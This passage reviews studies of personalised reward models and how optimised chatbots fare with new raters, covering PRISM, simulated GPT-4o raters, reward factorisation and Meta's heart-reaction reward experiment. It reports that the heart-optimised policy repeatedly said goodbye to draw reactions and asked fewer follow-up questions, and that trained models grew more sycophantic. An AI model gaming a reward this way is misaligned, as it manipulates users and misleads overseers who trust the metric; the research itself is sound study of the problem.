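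The study doesn't test new raters, because everyone in it had supplied training data. This may not matter much for the pooled model. An average participant contributed less than a thousandth of PRISM's data, so similar people who contributed nothing would probably have given similar ratings. This reasoning doesn't apply to the personal codes, or to people unlike PRISM's participants.

The trained models also wrote longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in an opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that participants would choose it. Adjusting for length greatly reduced the pooled model's advantage, but the model with personal codes kept a significant lead over the ordinary model. *FSPO* (2025), another human study of personalised answers, tried to avoid this problem by prompting the unpersonalised model to match the average length of the personalised answers.

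Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Some simulated users held their own conversations, and others read the participants' actual conversations. With all trials combined, those who held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same order as people did, while those who read the participants' conversations swapped the top two. Simulated users picked the individual participant's favourite only 32% of the time when they held their own conversations and only 40% when they read the participant's, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users who held their own conversations also ranked the first model listed as the best in 45% of trials, and the last model listed as the best in 7%. A newer model might do better, but these simulated users could not have identified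 the individuals whom optimisation had made worse off.

### Ratings from new people

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a small study that comes closer to combining the two changes. The study recruited 28 volunteers who had played no part in training the reward basis, which was learned from synthetic data. Each volunteer first made 15 choices, which determined their weights, and then chose 15 times between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to those weights. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57–77%).

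New people liked outputs adjusted to a reward fitted from only 15 of their choices. But the comparison doesn't show that they liked the personalisation itself, because changes that please almost everyone could also beat the original answer. Including answers adapted to the average volunteer's weights, or to another volunteer's, could have separated the two explanations. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which suggests that the method worked much better for some volunteers than for others.

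In the largest test, from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been optimised for hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts.

They then trained two policies partly on this reward, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of these or to a version trained without it. Each version answered at least a million prompts:

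| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward generalised well to new reactions, since stronger optimisation brought more hearts. The harm was in behaviour that the rate of hearts did not measure. Users often react to a friendly farewell, so the most strongly optimised policy sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had not finished. Both optimised policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions. If Han and colleagues had checked only the rate of hearts, the most strongly optimised policy would have looked best.

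This experiment is weaker evidence about a change of raters because the training reactions came from users of the same chatbot and the published results average over all users. Hearts are also rare, at about one per thousand messages, so the figures leave out most users' opinions.

None of these studies compared familiar and new raters on the same optimised outputs. A direct test would have both groups choose between reference and optimised outputs at several KL budgets. If the illustration is roughly right, the difference in average gain between the groups should double each time the budget quadruples. If the reward model instead overrates some outputs that nobody likes, both groups should start to prefer the reference outputs at about the same budget.

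Immediate choices can also reward behaviour that people would not want over a longer period. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the trained models were more sycophantic and did more to build a relationship with the user, and participants rated conversations higher when they contained more of both. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Those whose model drew on past conversations or a survey came to differ from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. The researchers personalised these models without optimising a reward, but the same design could be used to test an optimised policy on new raters for longer than a single conversation.
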